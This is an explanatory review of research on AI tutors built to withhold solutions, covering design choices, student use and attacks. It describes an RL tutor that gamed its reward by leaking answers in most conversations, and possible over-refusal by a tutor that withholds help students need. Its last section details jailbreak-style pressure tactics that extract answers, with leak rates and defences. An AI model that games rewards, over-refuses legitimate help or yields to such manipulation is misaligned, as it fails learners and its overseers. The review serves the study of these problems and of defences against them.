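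If the assistant confirms or rejects every answer a student proposes, the student can also get the solution by guessing and checking, as in a tutoring system. If it refuses to confirm anything, a student who has honestly worked out 65 can't find out whether that is right, which is over-refusal. A designer might instruct the assistant to ask for the working before it marks an answer. This would slow guessing, though a student could invent some working for each guess.

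### Giving the model the worked solution

The designer must also decide whether to put the worked solution in the prompt. A model that has the solution can compare the student's steps to correct ones and should give better hints. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues gave their tutors the solution and instructed them not to reveal it.

Macina and colleagues found some evidence that giving a model the correct solution helps it tutor. They trained a small language model to write a teacher's next reply and measured how closely its wording matched a human teacher's. The score was 8.0 out of 100 when the model received only the conversation, 8.3 when it also received the student's incorrect solution, 8.6 with the question, and 9.5 with the correct solution. The correct solution helped most, but the difference is small. They also warn that a higher score on measures like this one may mean that the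 model is telling the student more.

Even with the solution, a chatbot can give inaccurate feedback. ChatGPT had the solution in the 2023 evaluation, but the experts judged only 43% of its replies correct, compared with 98% of the human teachers'. If the solution contains a mistake, the chatbot may steer a student who was right towards the wrong answer.

The main disadvantage of giving the model the solution is that the model can copy it into a reply, even for a problem it could not have solved. Without the solution, the model may still solve the problem itself and reveal the answer. The Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, correctly answers 87% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. Leaving out the solution therefore does little to keep the answers to this kind of schoolwork from students. On the remaining 13%, a tutor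 without the solution may reject a correct answer or lead the student through faulty working.

### Separating the solver from the tutor

Another design uses one model to analyse the problem and a second to talk to the student. Zhao and colleagues mention systems that reduce leakage by limiting the information given to the tutoring model.

Suppose a student working on the triangle subtracts 40 from 180 and proposes 140 as the third angle. The solving model has the full solution but sends the tutoring model only a short note that the student forgot one of the known angles, so the tutoring model has no worked solution to copy out. It then asks the student which angles they have subtracted so far.

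One weak point of this arrangement is that the solving model has to read the student's work to diagnose the error. A message written to extract the answer therefore reaches that model too and may affect the note it passes on. The designer can keep the answer out of the note by restricting it to a few fixed options, such as "right", "wrong" or the number of a prepared hint.

The other weak point is that the tutoring model may be able to solve the problem itself. The designer could choose a model too weak to solve it, but that model would probably also be worse at understanding what the student writes. It is safer to have the model only choose among prepared hints. The answer then can't appear unless a hint contains it. However, the system becomes a hint sequence with a conversational way of choosing the next hint, and it can respond only to difficulties the designer foresaw.

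### Checking replies before the student sees them

A designer can also let the tutor write freely and check each reply before sending it. In the system Zhao and colleagues built, a second model judges whether the tutor's draft gives away the answer. If it does, a third model rewrites it, and the student sees only the rewrite.

Zhao and colleagues judged leakage in their experiments with a simple filter followed by a language model. The filter passes a reply to the model only if it contains the digits of the final answer. The filter isn't enough alone because those digits may also appear in the question. If a triangle has angles of 40 and 70 degrees, for example, the third angle is also 70, so the filter would flag any reply that quoted the question. On 30 tutor replies, the judge's agreement with human annotators averaged a kappa of 0.81. That is high, but 30 replies are too few to show how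 the judge handles unusual ones.

A digit filter would miss "sixty-five", or a hint that the angle is half of 130. It also helps little when the solution is an essay or a computer program, which has no single number to look for. The second model must then decide how much of the solution a reply can reveal, and two teachers might disagree about that.

A check on single replies can also miss a solution given over several replies. "Subtract 40 from 180" is a reasonable hint, and so is "now subtract 75 from what you have", but together they are the whole solution. The checker needs the earlier conversation to catch this, and also to avoid flagging a reply like "Yes, 65 is right" when the student has just proposed 65. Macina and colleagues therefore counted an answer as told only if the tutor gave it before the student reached it.

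Checking also takes time and money, since every reply requires at least one extra call to a model, and a rewrite requires another.

### Training a tutor on teachers' conversations

The remaining approach is to change the model itself. Macina and colleagues did this by imitation. They recruited 91 people with teaching experience to tutor a simulated student, collected 2,861 conversations, and trained small models to reply as the teachers had. They then compared the tutors in conversations of up to ten turns with a simulated student:

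| Tutor | Student reached the correct answer | Tutor gave the answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Program that only asks "What is the next step?" | 25% | 0% |
| Small model trained on the teachers' conversations | 39% | 4% |
| ChatGPT with instructions | 53% | 32% |
| Human teachers | 82% | 4% |

The trained model gave away the answer as rarely as the teachers but helped far less. The program in the first row never leaks the answer because it contains no information about the problem, and its student still succeeded a quarter of the time. A low leakage rate is therefore of little use for judging a tutor without some measure of the student's progress.

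The teachers were less strict than a chatbot that must never disclose a solution. They reported resolving the student's confusion in almost 89% of conversations, including about 14% in which they had to reveal most of the answer. They also told students more as a conversation went on, usually because the student was stuck on one part of the problem. Bottom-out hints serve a similar purpose.

### Training with rewards and penalties

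Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different behaviours and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Their tutor was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and another language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, played the student. They trained the tutor on 10,000 maths problems, each with a single numerical answer. Llama could solve every problem some of the time, but at most 60% of the time, which left room for a tutor to help.

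For each problem, the two models held eight conversations of up to 16 turns. The student started some of them with an attempted solution, and the tutor started the others. After each conversation, the student model answered the problem several times, and the share of correct answers measured its success.

Another language model read the conversation and judged whether the tutor had leaked the answer and whether its guidance was helpful. It judged each question twice, and a single unfavourable verdict out of the four triggered a penalty:

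Reward = share of the student's later answers that are correct − penalty (if any verdict is unfavourable)

The training method compared the eight rewards for the same problem. It made the tutor's wording in the higher-reward conversations more likely and its wording in the lower-reward ones less likely.

The size of the penalty determines whether the tutor gets a higher reward for stating the solution than for giving only hints. Suppose the penalty is 0.75. If the tutor states the solution and the student then answers correctly every time, the reward is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If the tutor gives only hints and the student is right half the time, the reward is 0.5, so training favours hints. But if the student would be right only 10% of the time with hints, stating the solution gives the higher reward (0.25 against 0.1). In general, stating the solution gives a higher reward if it raises the student's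 success rate by more than the penalty. The success rate can't rise by more than 1, so with a penalty above 1 stating the solution should never give a higher reward, provided the judge notices when the tutor does it.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained tutors with different penalties and tested them on 500 new problems. A different model judged leakage in the test, so that a tutor could not score well just by exploiting the training judge's blind spots. The gain is the increase in the student's success rate from before the conversation to after it:

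| Tutor | Gain (percentage points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Penalty of 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Penalty of 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Penalty of 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| No reward for the student's success | 7.6 | 3.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to give the solution almost every time, which is the easiest way to make a student's next answer correct. A penalty of 0.5 cut leakage by more than 60 points but reduced the gain in student success by only 5, so most of the leaked solutions had done little to help students succeed. Further cuts in leakage reduced the gain more. When the researchers removed the reward for success and left only the judge's approval, the tutor leaked the least but was also the least helpful to students.

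The figures don't change smoothly from one penalty to the next, perhaps because of chance differences between training runs. Tutors with a penalty of 1.25 still leaked in 15% of conversations, although giving away the solution should not have increased their reward. The training judge may have missed some leaks, or training may have weakened the habit without removing it.

An experimental 2.0 version of LearnLM, Google's specialised tutoring model, leaked the solution in only 0.9% of conversations, but the student's success rose by just 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that its training may penalise leaking too heavily for students who need more direct guidance. That would be a form of over-refusal. But LearnLM also scored highest on a separate automated measure of teaching quality, and a real student might have made better use of its questions than Llama did.

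The gains are hard to interpret as learning. The student answers the same problem right after the conversation, so copying a leaked solution counts as success, and much of the 36-point gain without a penalty must come from copying. The gains of the tutors that rarely leaked are better evidence of useful help. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would come later and use new problems, and that they had not tried the tutor with real students.

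Imitation worked less well here than in the 2023 study. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained another copy of the Qwen model only on conversations that the judge had accepted, and it leaked the solution in 36% of test conversations, more often than before training. One difference between the studies is that these examples came from a language model instead of teachers.

The tutor could still solve problems after reinforcement learning. One of the trained versions scored 86.1% on the grade-school word problems, compared with 86.8% before training. This ability helps keep its hints accurate, but it also means that a student may still be able to extract the solution.

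### Study mode and other products

Khan Academy's Khanmigo and the "duck" chatbot for CS50, Harvard's introductory computer science course, were built as tutors that withhold solutions. ChatGPT's study mode, guided learning in Google's Gemini and the learning mode in Anthropic's Claude also withhold solutions, but they are settings within general-purpose chatbots that can give full answers.

If a student in study mode asks outright for the answer, ChatGPT replies that working it out is a better way to learn, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025). The student can then turn study mode off mid-conversation and ask again. In the current desktop version, pressing backspace once turns it off, according to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*.

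OpenAI also says that study mode may sometimes give a direct answer, but doesn't specify when it must, so study mode has no equivalent of the bottom-out hint. The reliable way for a stuck student to get the answer is to turn study mode off, much like using the "system select" button in the 1980s geometry tutor.

Administrators of some ChatGPT Edu workspaces, which OpenAI provides to educational institutions, can require study mode so that students can't turn it off. The requirement doesn't cover Projects, which group related chats, or GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT. A student could avoid it by opening one of those, if the workspace allows them, or by using a personal account.

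In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that applies automatically to users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). If a teenager seems to be trying to take a shortcut on an assignment, a "responsible homework reminder" directs them to study mode. Teenagers and parents can also schedule "study hours", during which new chats start in study mode.

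The reminder is weaker than a ban on giving answers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, the help page for the new version, says only that reminders "may suggest" study mode, so a teenager can presumably decline and continue in an ordinary chat. The model's response, rather than a fixed rule, then seems to determine whether the teenager gets the solution.

Parents can make the restriction firmer, but not absolute:

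| Arrangement | Can the student switch it off? | Where it doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Study mode chosen by the student | Yes, at any time | Any chat where the student hasn't selected it |
| Study mode required by an Edu administrator | No | Projects and GPTs |
| Study hours set by a parent | Not the schedule, but the student can unlink the accounts | Existing chats, Projects and GPTs |
| Homework reminder for teenagers | It appears automatically, but only suggests study mode | Accounts that OpenAI treats as adult |

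Study hours are off by default. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* states that a teenager can't change settings a parent manages while their accounts are linked, but can unlink the accounts at any time, which notifies the parent. A teenager can avoid study hours without triggering that notification by continuing a chat from before they began, since the schedule affects only new chats.

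The homework reminder also depends on uncertain judgements about whether the user is under 18 and whether the request is an attempt to avoid the work. A teenager misclassified as an adult gets no reminder, and a teenager who has finished an exercise and wants to check the solution may get one by mistake. A mistaken reminder does the student little harm because it is only a suggestion.

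## What students do with chatbots that withhold solutions

Most of the evidence on how students use chatbots that withhold solutions comes from university programming and cybersecurity courses. In three courses where researchers counted, students asked outright for the solution in roughly 4% to 11% of their messages. These figures cover only explicit requests, and a student can get much of a solution without making one.

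### Asking for the answer

CodeHelp and the CS50 duck, both from 2023, were among the first course assistants designed to help with programming without writing the student's code. In an introductory course that used CodeHelp, 49 of the 52 students tried it (Liffiton, Savelka and colleagues, *CodeHelp*, 2023). About half sent 30 or more queries, and one sent more than 600.

Liffiton and colleagues did not count how many queries asked for a solution, but they give an example of one. A student entered only the text of an exercise, which was to write a loop that prints a word backwards, one letter per line. CodeHelp described in words how to build the loop. Pasting the question takes even less effort than asking for the answer, and a count of messages such as "give me the code" could miss such queries.

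Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2024) report in *CodeAid* on an AI assistant that was available for a semester to more than 700 students on a second-year C programming course. The 372 students who used it asked 8,132 questions and 1,986 follow-ups. The researchers classified a sample of 1,749 questions and found that 185, or about one in ten, were direct requests for code.

CodeAid produced a code solution of one to three lines in 37 of its replies to these questions. Even if all 37 went to students who had asked for code, four out of five direct requests failed. However, another 6% of replies contained pseudo-code (a plain-language version of a program) for a specific behaviour the student wanted. A student who receives pseudo-code still has to write the C code but no longer has to work out the method.

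*Tutor, Not Solver* (2026) examines a smaller set of logs from PeteChat, a chatbot for an undergraduate Python course, recorded before its designers added guardrails. Students sought a direct answer in 10 of their 142 messages (7%). The paper separately classifies 19 messages as testing the system's boundaries, including 11 of the 50 about homework. The logs contain only 31 conversations, so a few curious or determined students could account for most of the boundary testing.

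*Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study. In spring 2025, 309 students on a cybersecurity course sent 142,526 messages to SENSAI, a tutor instructed to guide them by asking questions. The students were working on challenges, worth 80% of the course grade, in which they had to break into a practice computer system and find a hidden piece of text. The researchers classified 4,000 messages by hand and used a language model to classify the full set. Only 3.5% were direct requests for a solution.

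| Assistant | Amount of use | Asked outright for the answer | Persistence after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeHelp | 49 students | Not counted | Not recorded, because students could not send follow-ups |
| CodeAid | 372 students, 8,132 questions | About 10% of a sample | Not counted |
| PeteChat before guardrails | 31 conversations, 142 student messages | 7% | No guardrails yet |
| SENSAI | 309 students, 142,526 messages | 3.5% | Only repeated requests within a conversation |

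Many students may ask for solutions even when such requests are a small share of messages. The SENSAI students sent an average of 461 messages each, so 3.5% comes to about 16 requests per student. Almost everyone may have asked a few times, or a small group may have asked constantly.

The figure may also understate how much students wanted solutions. SENSAI had no solution to give, which Tompkins and colleagues expected to discourage extraction. Students had also agreed to let researchers collect their conversations. In an end-of-course survey, about three-quarters of them said they used AI outside the course at least two or three times a week. A student who wanted the whole solution could have asked another chatbot, and the request would not have appeared in the logs.

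If direct requests are this rare, a strict assistant may interfere with more honest questions than attempts to get the answer. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) allows its tutor's checking model to send back at most 5% of the replies to students who genuinely need help with code. If 35 of 1,000 messages asked for the solution and the other 965 were genuine requests for help with code, a checker at that limit would send back the replies to 48 genuine requests, which is more than the 35 requests for the solution.

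### Asking again

None of these studies reports how many students persisted after a refusal. CodeHelp treated every query as new because its designers thought a language model was more likely to go wrong in a long conversation. A student who didn't like the reply could only submit the form again. Kazemitabaar and colleagues classified students' original questions but not their follow-ups, where persistence would appear.

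The best available substitute comes from the cybersecurity course. Tompkins and colleagues sorted conversations into three styles. "Short" conversations have only a few messages. "Proactive" ones tend to begin with a focused question, and "Reactive" ones with a confused student, who then repeatedly submits code and error messages. The researchers report how many conversations of the last two styles contained a direct request for the solution, and how many contained more than one:

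| Style | At least one request | More than one request | Share of those who asked that asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 11.8% | 1.8% | 15% |
| Reactive | 25.8% | 10.9% | 42% |

The last column is the second figure divided by the first. Asking again was fairly common in Reactive conversations, but it is only a rough measure of persistence. The tutor may have helped after the first request, and the student may have asked about something else the second time. A conversation also includes everything a student wrote about one challenge, so two requests could be days apart. Reactive conversations may also have been longer, which would give students more chances to ask twice.

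Many students probably give up or move on without pressing the chatbot further. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,406 student enrolments in 200 university classes with a general course assistant. It divided 188,463 exchanges into 113,255 sessions, each on a single topic, an average of 1.7 exchanges per session. At least a third of the sessions must have consisted of one question and one reply. This assistant drew on lecture slides and textbooks and was not necessarily set up to withhold anything, so students may have stopped because they had what they wanted.

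### Getting the solution without asking for it

A Reactive conversation can work like a hint sequence even if the student never asks for the solution. SENSAI automatically received the student's latest saved file and recent commands with each message. A student could therefore write "it still doesn't work" after every failed attempt and apply whatever change the tutor suggested. After ten rounds, the student might have most of a solution, and the log would contain no direct request for it.

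The same messages could also come from a student who is learning, since running the code, reading the error and asking about it is a normal way to program. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know whether the student tried to understand each suggestion before applying it. The same problem arises in measuring what students do with a bottom-out hint.

Students completed the challenge at almost the same rate in Reactive and Proactive conversations in the introductory part of the course, but in the most advanced part, the completion rate was 14.3 percentage points higher in Proactive conversations. The Reactive style may not have caused this difference, because a student who is already lost can't easily begin with a focused question, and more students are lost when the material is hard.

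In the classes Chen and colleagues studied, 10.4% of sessions showed what they call shallow engagement, in which students often copied and pasted. Students who used the assistant this way tended to do so again in later sessions, while those who engaged deeply switched between styles more readily. This suggests a habit, although students may also keep pasting because they keep getting the same kind of assignment.

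The logs contain little evidence about students who propose guesses and wait for the chatbot to confirm one. About 5% of the questions in the CodeAid sample asked what a piece of code would do or whether it contained errors, but this is mostly ordinary checking. Asking the chatbot to confirm a guess is probably less useful in programming than in maths, because a student can test a program by running it. In the cybersecurity course, students submitted the hidden text to the course website, which checked whether it was right. A maths student who wants to know whether the third angle is 65 degrees has more reason to ask the chatbot, so these courses may not be a good guide to how often maths students do this.

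### Leaving for another chatbot

The simplest response to a refusal is to use another tool. The course that used CodeAid banned other AI tools for coursework, so Kazemitabaar and colleagues asked about them in an anonymous survey after final grades were in. Of the 200 students who replied, 38% had used both CodeAid and ChatGPT, and 19% had used only ChatGPT. More than half had therefore broken the ban or come close to it.

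CodeAid's refusals were only part of the reason students used ChatGPT. They liked its code examples, but also its longer input limit and simpler interface, and those who used both tools said they learned more about C from ChatGPT. It is unclear from the survey how many students went to ChatGPT straight after CodeAid withheld something. Several of the eight programming teachers the researchers interviewed worried about students switching, and some suggested that the assistant should reveal the code after repeated failed attempts, which would amount to adding a bottom-out hint.

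In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave students a chatbot that withheld code. After starting a chat, however, students could get the code by pressing a "See Solution" button in the same tool. The teachers told the class that they were welcome to use every feature, so pressing the button wasn't gaming in any strict sense.

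Half of the 885 students pressed the button on at least one of three problems, and 14% pressed it on all three. It was pressed by 39% of students on a task to write a function that tests for prime numbers, 17% on a short debugging task that needed one small correction, and 38% on a debugging task with a grid of numbers. Many students apparently decided problem by problem, although the 39% may include some who were just curious about a new button. The most common reasons students gave were wanting help with the problem, lack of time, poor self-control and curiosity.

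Students who pressed the button on all three problems averaged 66% on the course's supervised exams, compared with 72% to 73% for everyone else. This is probably because weaker students wanted the solution more often. A single weekly lab could hardly have lowered anyone's average across three exams by six or seven points.

The results suggest that students want solutions considerably more often than they ask chatbots for them. In Kapoor and colleagues' lab, where students could get a solution with one click and nobody disapproved, nearly a third took it on an average problem. Liffiton and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which beginners with an AI code generator built into their programming tool submitted its code unchanged 49% of the time. If students have to argue with a chatbot for the same code, most of those who want it may use another product or do the exercise themselves.

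### Practice and exam results in high-school mathematics

Logs can't show whether withholding solutions helps students learn. Researchers have to compare groups to find that out, and such comparisons are becoming more common. In November 2026, Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 papers with causal evidence on generative AI in education, up from 20 in its March review.

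The best-known experiment is still the one in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a 2024 working paper by Bastani and colleagues. The journal PNAS published it in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised maths problems in one of three ways: with their usual materials and no chatbot, with a plain version of GPT-4, or with a version that had guardrails and gave hints instead of answers. They then took an exam with no help. The results below are relative to the students without a chatbot:

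| Chatbot during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 with guardrails | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Axios' *Findings from new AI tutor study could shape Bay Area classrooms* (2024) attributes the poor exam results to students copying and pasting answers, which left them less engaged with the material. Researchers gave the same explanation for the harm from gaming the system, and it fits the pattern of students doing better in practice and worse on exams.

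The two chatbots in the experiment, which is often cited as evidence for withholding solutions, also differed in other ways. The guarded version's prompt contained the correct solution to each problem and teachers' advice about common mistakes. The plain version had neither, and its answers were right only about half the time. Some of the harm might therefore have come from students learning incorrect methods, and some of the guarded version's benefit from better information.

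Students with the plain version probably copied answers, some of which were wrong, and missed the practice they needed. The chatbot's mistakes are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because if they had mainly confused students, practice scores should have suffered too, and these students still did much better in practice than those with no chatbot. The solutions and advice in the guarded version's prompt probably account for much of the very large practice gain among students who used it.

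The guarded version more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores about where they would have been with no chatbot. Its hints may have led students so closely through each problem that they got the right answer without learning to find it alone. Withholding solutions still seems to have prevented harm in this experiment.

### The Maryland course assistant

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* reports a more worrying result from a trial at the University of Maryland. Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add a study assistant to their courses in fall 2025. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and answered questions from course materials. The trial covered 2,379 students in subjects from the sciences to the humanities.

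In the most closely matched comparison, between sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. Across all courses, the difference was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical support (p < 0.10). Students with access also took part less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes, by 0.90 standard deviations in the matched courses. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents did not go to college, as for other students.

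Taken at face value, the trial suggests that even a chatbot built around the course does substantial harm. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) argues that such a large effect is implausible because so few students used the chatbot. Only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had just one session. Most courses had almost no use at all.

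A simple calculation supports the objection. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, the 15% who did must account for the entire average loss of 0.37 standard deviations. Their grades would have had to fall by 0.37 / 0.15, or about 2.5 standard deviations (25 marks out of 100 in the example above). Their participation would have had to fall by 6 standard deviations. Neither drop is believable, particularly for students who opened the assistant once.

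Any real effect must therefore have reached students who did not use the assistant. The newsletter writer L O L G O P (2026) notes in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* that grades fell among non-users too, and suggests that having an assistant in the course made AI use seem more expected or acceptable. Students might then have turned more to ChatGPT. This is possible, but Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that students had access to other AI tools anyway. For it to explain the drop, a link on a course page would have had to change their habits a great deal.

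A more ordinary possibility is that the instructors in the two groups differed by chance. The trial assigned 15 instructors to each group, and fewer took part in the comparison within the same course. Instructors decide how hard to mark and how many quizzes and discussions to put online. If a few of those with the assistant set fewer online activities, recorded participation would fall even if students behaved as before. A large imbalance of this kind is unlikely when hundreds of instructors are randomised, but much more likely with 30.

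The abstract of the paper's October 2026 version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, concludes that an AI tutor "may displace" existing learning activities, while the other version's abstract says only that it "may reduce" engagement with them. The weaker wording is easier to defend because most students never opened the assistant, so they can't have replaced their coursework with it. The university's provost told Palmer that the study had no clear findings, and the university has held back from offering the assistant to all students.

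The trial provides almost no evidence about withholding solutions, because the assistant answered directly by default. It had a tutor mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two instructors had it on at the end of the term. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish the effects of a more guided tutor.

The students' requests are also hard to compare with those in the programming courses. Liu and colleagues report that 73.8% sought information, explanations or solutions. That category covers requests for a definition as well as requests for the answer to question 4, so the figure doesn't show what share were after answers. Only 0.7% of requests, or about 24 of the 3,460 that L O L G O P lists, asked for feedback on the student's own work. The older tutoring systems mostly provided feedback on a student's own steps.

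### Withholding or the rest of the design

Isolating the effect of withholding would require comparing two chatbots with the same model, course materials and worked solutions that differ only in whether they must withhold the solution. The high-school experiment comes closest, but its chatbots also differed in the information they were given about each problem. Other trials vary several things at once, or vary something other than withholding.

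Two economists at the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse tested Macro Buddy, a chatbot that guides students' reasoning instead of giving answers, in a macroeconomics course with 140 students. According to AM 590 The Answer's *We designed an AI tutor that helps college students reason*, students who used the chatbot and discussed with peers scored higher on exams than students who worked alone without it. The discussion could explain some or all of the difference. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* compared a course-specific tutor with ordinary teaching in a marketing course and found no significant difference in performance.

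The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) describes an experiment in Taiwan with about 800 high-school students learning Python in an online course. They all had the same AI tutor, which was designed to withhold answers. Half of them worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard. For the others, software chose the next problem based on how they were doing, much as a Cognitive Tutor does. AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* reports that the students with personalised problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten final exam, and links the gain to more time on task and better conversations with the tutor. Withholding can't explain the difference in scores, since both groups had the same tutor.

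How teachers use a chatbot may also matter. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts the Maryland trial with Liu's study of Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor that 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona could use. Teachers chose the problems. The half of students who solved at least two a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end standardised maths test than similar students who used the site less or not at all. However, students were not randomly assigned to use the site, so more motivated students may have done more problems.

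Students can also learn to ask for different things. Gallegos ran an experiment at a Chilean university with GPT-UAI, a course-specific assistant. Guidance on how to use it for learning moved students' conversations towards tutoring, raised final-exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations, and increased the chance of passing the exam by 12 percentage points. The older Help Tutor also changed how students sought help but did not improve their test scores. One possible reason for the difference is that students can get a different explanation from a chatbot by asking a better question, whereas a fixed hint stays the same even if they read it for four more seconds.

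## Experiments in extracting the answer from AI tutors

Course logs can't show how well an assistant that withholds answers would resist a determined student, because students ask outright for solutions fairly rarely and can easily go elsewhere. Researchers have therefore had language models play the student and try to extract the answer from a tutor. Two studies from 2026 did this on a large scale. Zhao and colleagues pressured tutors over long conversations. A different group, Zhao, Yu and colleagues, sent single messages in *SHAPE* and also checked whether tutors gave the answer to students who should have had it.

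### Six kinds of pressure

Zhao and colleagues used 240 arithmetic word problems, 60 at each of four levels of difficulty. The tutor had the correct answer and an instruction never to reveal it. Its instructions even warned that the student would beg, mislead and pretend to be stuck. In the first test, the student's messages came from a collection the researchers had written, so they didn't depend on what the tutor said. The table shows how often six tutors leaked the answer, on average, under each type of pressure:

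| Type of pressure | What the student does | Conversations with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Invented context | Makes up a reason why the tutor ought to reveal the answer | 74% |
| Rapport | Uses trust or friendliness to encourage disclosure | 67% |
| Reframed request | Presents the answer as a step towards something reasonable | 66% |
| Deliberate mistake | Gives a wrong answer in the hope of a correction | 64% |
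| Direct request | Demands the answer | 50% |
| Emotional pressure | Expresses distress or urgency | 47% |

These averages hide large differences between tutors. When the student simply demanded the answer, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters leaked it in 77% of conversations, and one with 32 billion in only 6%. But the larger model leaked the answer in 71% of conversations when the student invented a context to excuse the demand. Testing it only with plain demands would have made it seem almost secure.

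Deliberate mistakes are hard to defend against because they look the same as an honest student's wrong answers. A tutor that responds to errors by stating the right answer will reveal it whether the mistake was deliberate or not.

Special training in teaching did not help much. The tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained with rewards and penalties leaked the answer in 75% of conversations, the same as the ordinary Qwen model it came from, though it leaked later, at about the eighth turn on average instead of the fifth or sixth. It may have done badly because the simulated students in its training weren't trying to trick it. A tutor trained on conversations with teachers collected by Macina and colleagues leaked the answer in 67% of conversations.

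### Simulated students who solve the problem

A fixed set of messages can't exploit a careless hint. Zhao and colleagues therefore also had the small Qwen model play the student, with instructions to extract the answer by adapting to the tutor's replies. This attacker was surprisingly poor. Against the tutor with 32 billion parameters, it usually ended up stating the answer itself:

| Simulated student | Tutor leaked the answer | Student stated the answer first |
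|---|---|---|
| Instructed to attack | 4% | 75% |
| Also reasons before each message | 9% | 63% |
| Other models check and rewrite its messages | 13% | 56% |
| Trained on examples of attacks | 70% | 3% |

Each conversation ended as soon as the student or the tutor gave the answer, so a student who solved the problem early had no later chance to extract the answer from the tutor. This lowers the 4% figure somewhat. In the quarter of conversations where the student did not state the answer, the tutor revealed it about one time in six.

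The researchers had put the correct answer in the student's instructions and told it not to say it, so in some of the 75% the student may have let the answer slip instead of solving the problem. However, with the smaller tutor, the student stated the answer in 78% of conversations about the easiest problems and 47% of those about the hardest. Difficulty should make little difference if the student was just repeating a number it had been given. More likely, it often reached the solution by following the tutor's hints, as students are meant to.

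To get a stronger attacker, the researchers generated conversations about 1,000 other problems, with student messages drawn at random from all six types of pressure. They then trained the student model to imitate the students in these conversations. Leakage from the larger tutor rose from 4% to 70%, although the tutor had not changed. A low leakage rate may therefore mean only that the attacker was weak.

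The attacker's success depended heavily on the type of pressure in its training examples. An attacker trained only on direct requests, emotional pressure and deliberate mistakes got the answer from the same tutor in 24% of conversations, while one trained only on the three more persuasive types got it in 74%. Both attackers could keep asking, so persistence alone can't explain the difference.

The trained attacker is probably more persistent and inventive than most students, but a student needs only one message that works and can share it with the rest of the class.

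Programming was much easier to attack than arithmetic. With the small Qwen model as tutor, even the student that was only instructed to attack got a working program in 76% of conversations, compared with 14% for arithmetic answers. The trained attacker got one in 88%. The researchers ran the tutor's code against standard tests, so these figures don't depend on anyone's judgement of what counts as a leak. The tutor typically gave a plan first, then fragments of code, and finally joined them into a complete function. A tutor can hardly help with a program without supplying parts of it, whereas a number is either in a reply or not. Most of the evidence about real students comes from programming courses, so this weakness may matter more in practice than the arithmetic results.

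### Reasoning before replying

Zhao and colleagues tested two defences. One was their system of two additional models that check and rewrite the tutor's drafts. In the other, the tutor first writes private notes on how to guide the student without giving the answer, and the student sees only the reply that follows. The table shows leakage to the trained attacker:

| Tutor | No defence | Checking and rewriting | Private reasoning |
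|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 34% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 82% | 61% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 70% | 4% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 80% | 8% | 8% |

Private reasoning worked at least as well as the two additional models, and it requires only a change to the instructions. It reduced leakage less for the smallest Qwen model, perhaps because a weak model can write a plan to withhold the answer and then fail to follow it. It was also less effective in programming, where the smallest model's leakage fell from 88% to 41%. The largest Qwen tutor leaked more than the middle one both with and without a defence, so the results do not support the idea that size alone makes a model safer.

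The researchers did not assess the quality of the hints, but some indirect evidence suggests that the hints still worked. The student that was only instructed to attack, and mostly solved the problems, stated the answer in 75% of conversations with the plain 32-billion-parameter tutor and 73% with the reasoning one. This evidence is weak because the student already had the answer.

GPT-5 was much harder to break, even without any added defence. It leaked the answer to the trained attacker on 11 of the 240 problems (4.58%). GPT-5 normally reasons before it replies, so it may already have had something like the better defence.

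The figure excludes some hints that come close to stating the answer. In one conversation, GPT-5 indicated that the answer was a whole number in a narrow range, such as between 9 and 11. The researchers did not count this as a leak because the tutor had not stated the answer. But that range leaves at most three possibilities, and a student can try them all in seconds if the homework website marks each attempt.

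### The arithmetic of persistence

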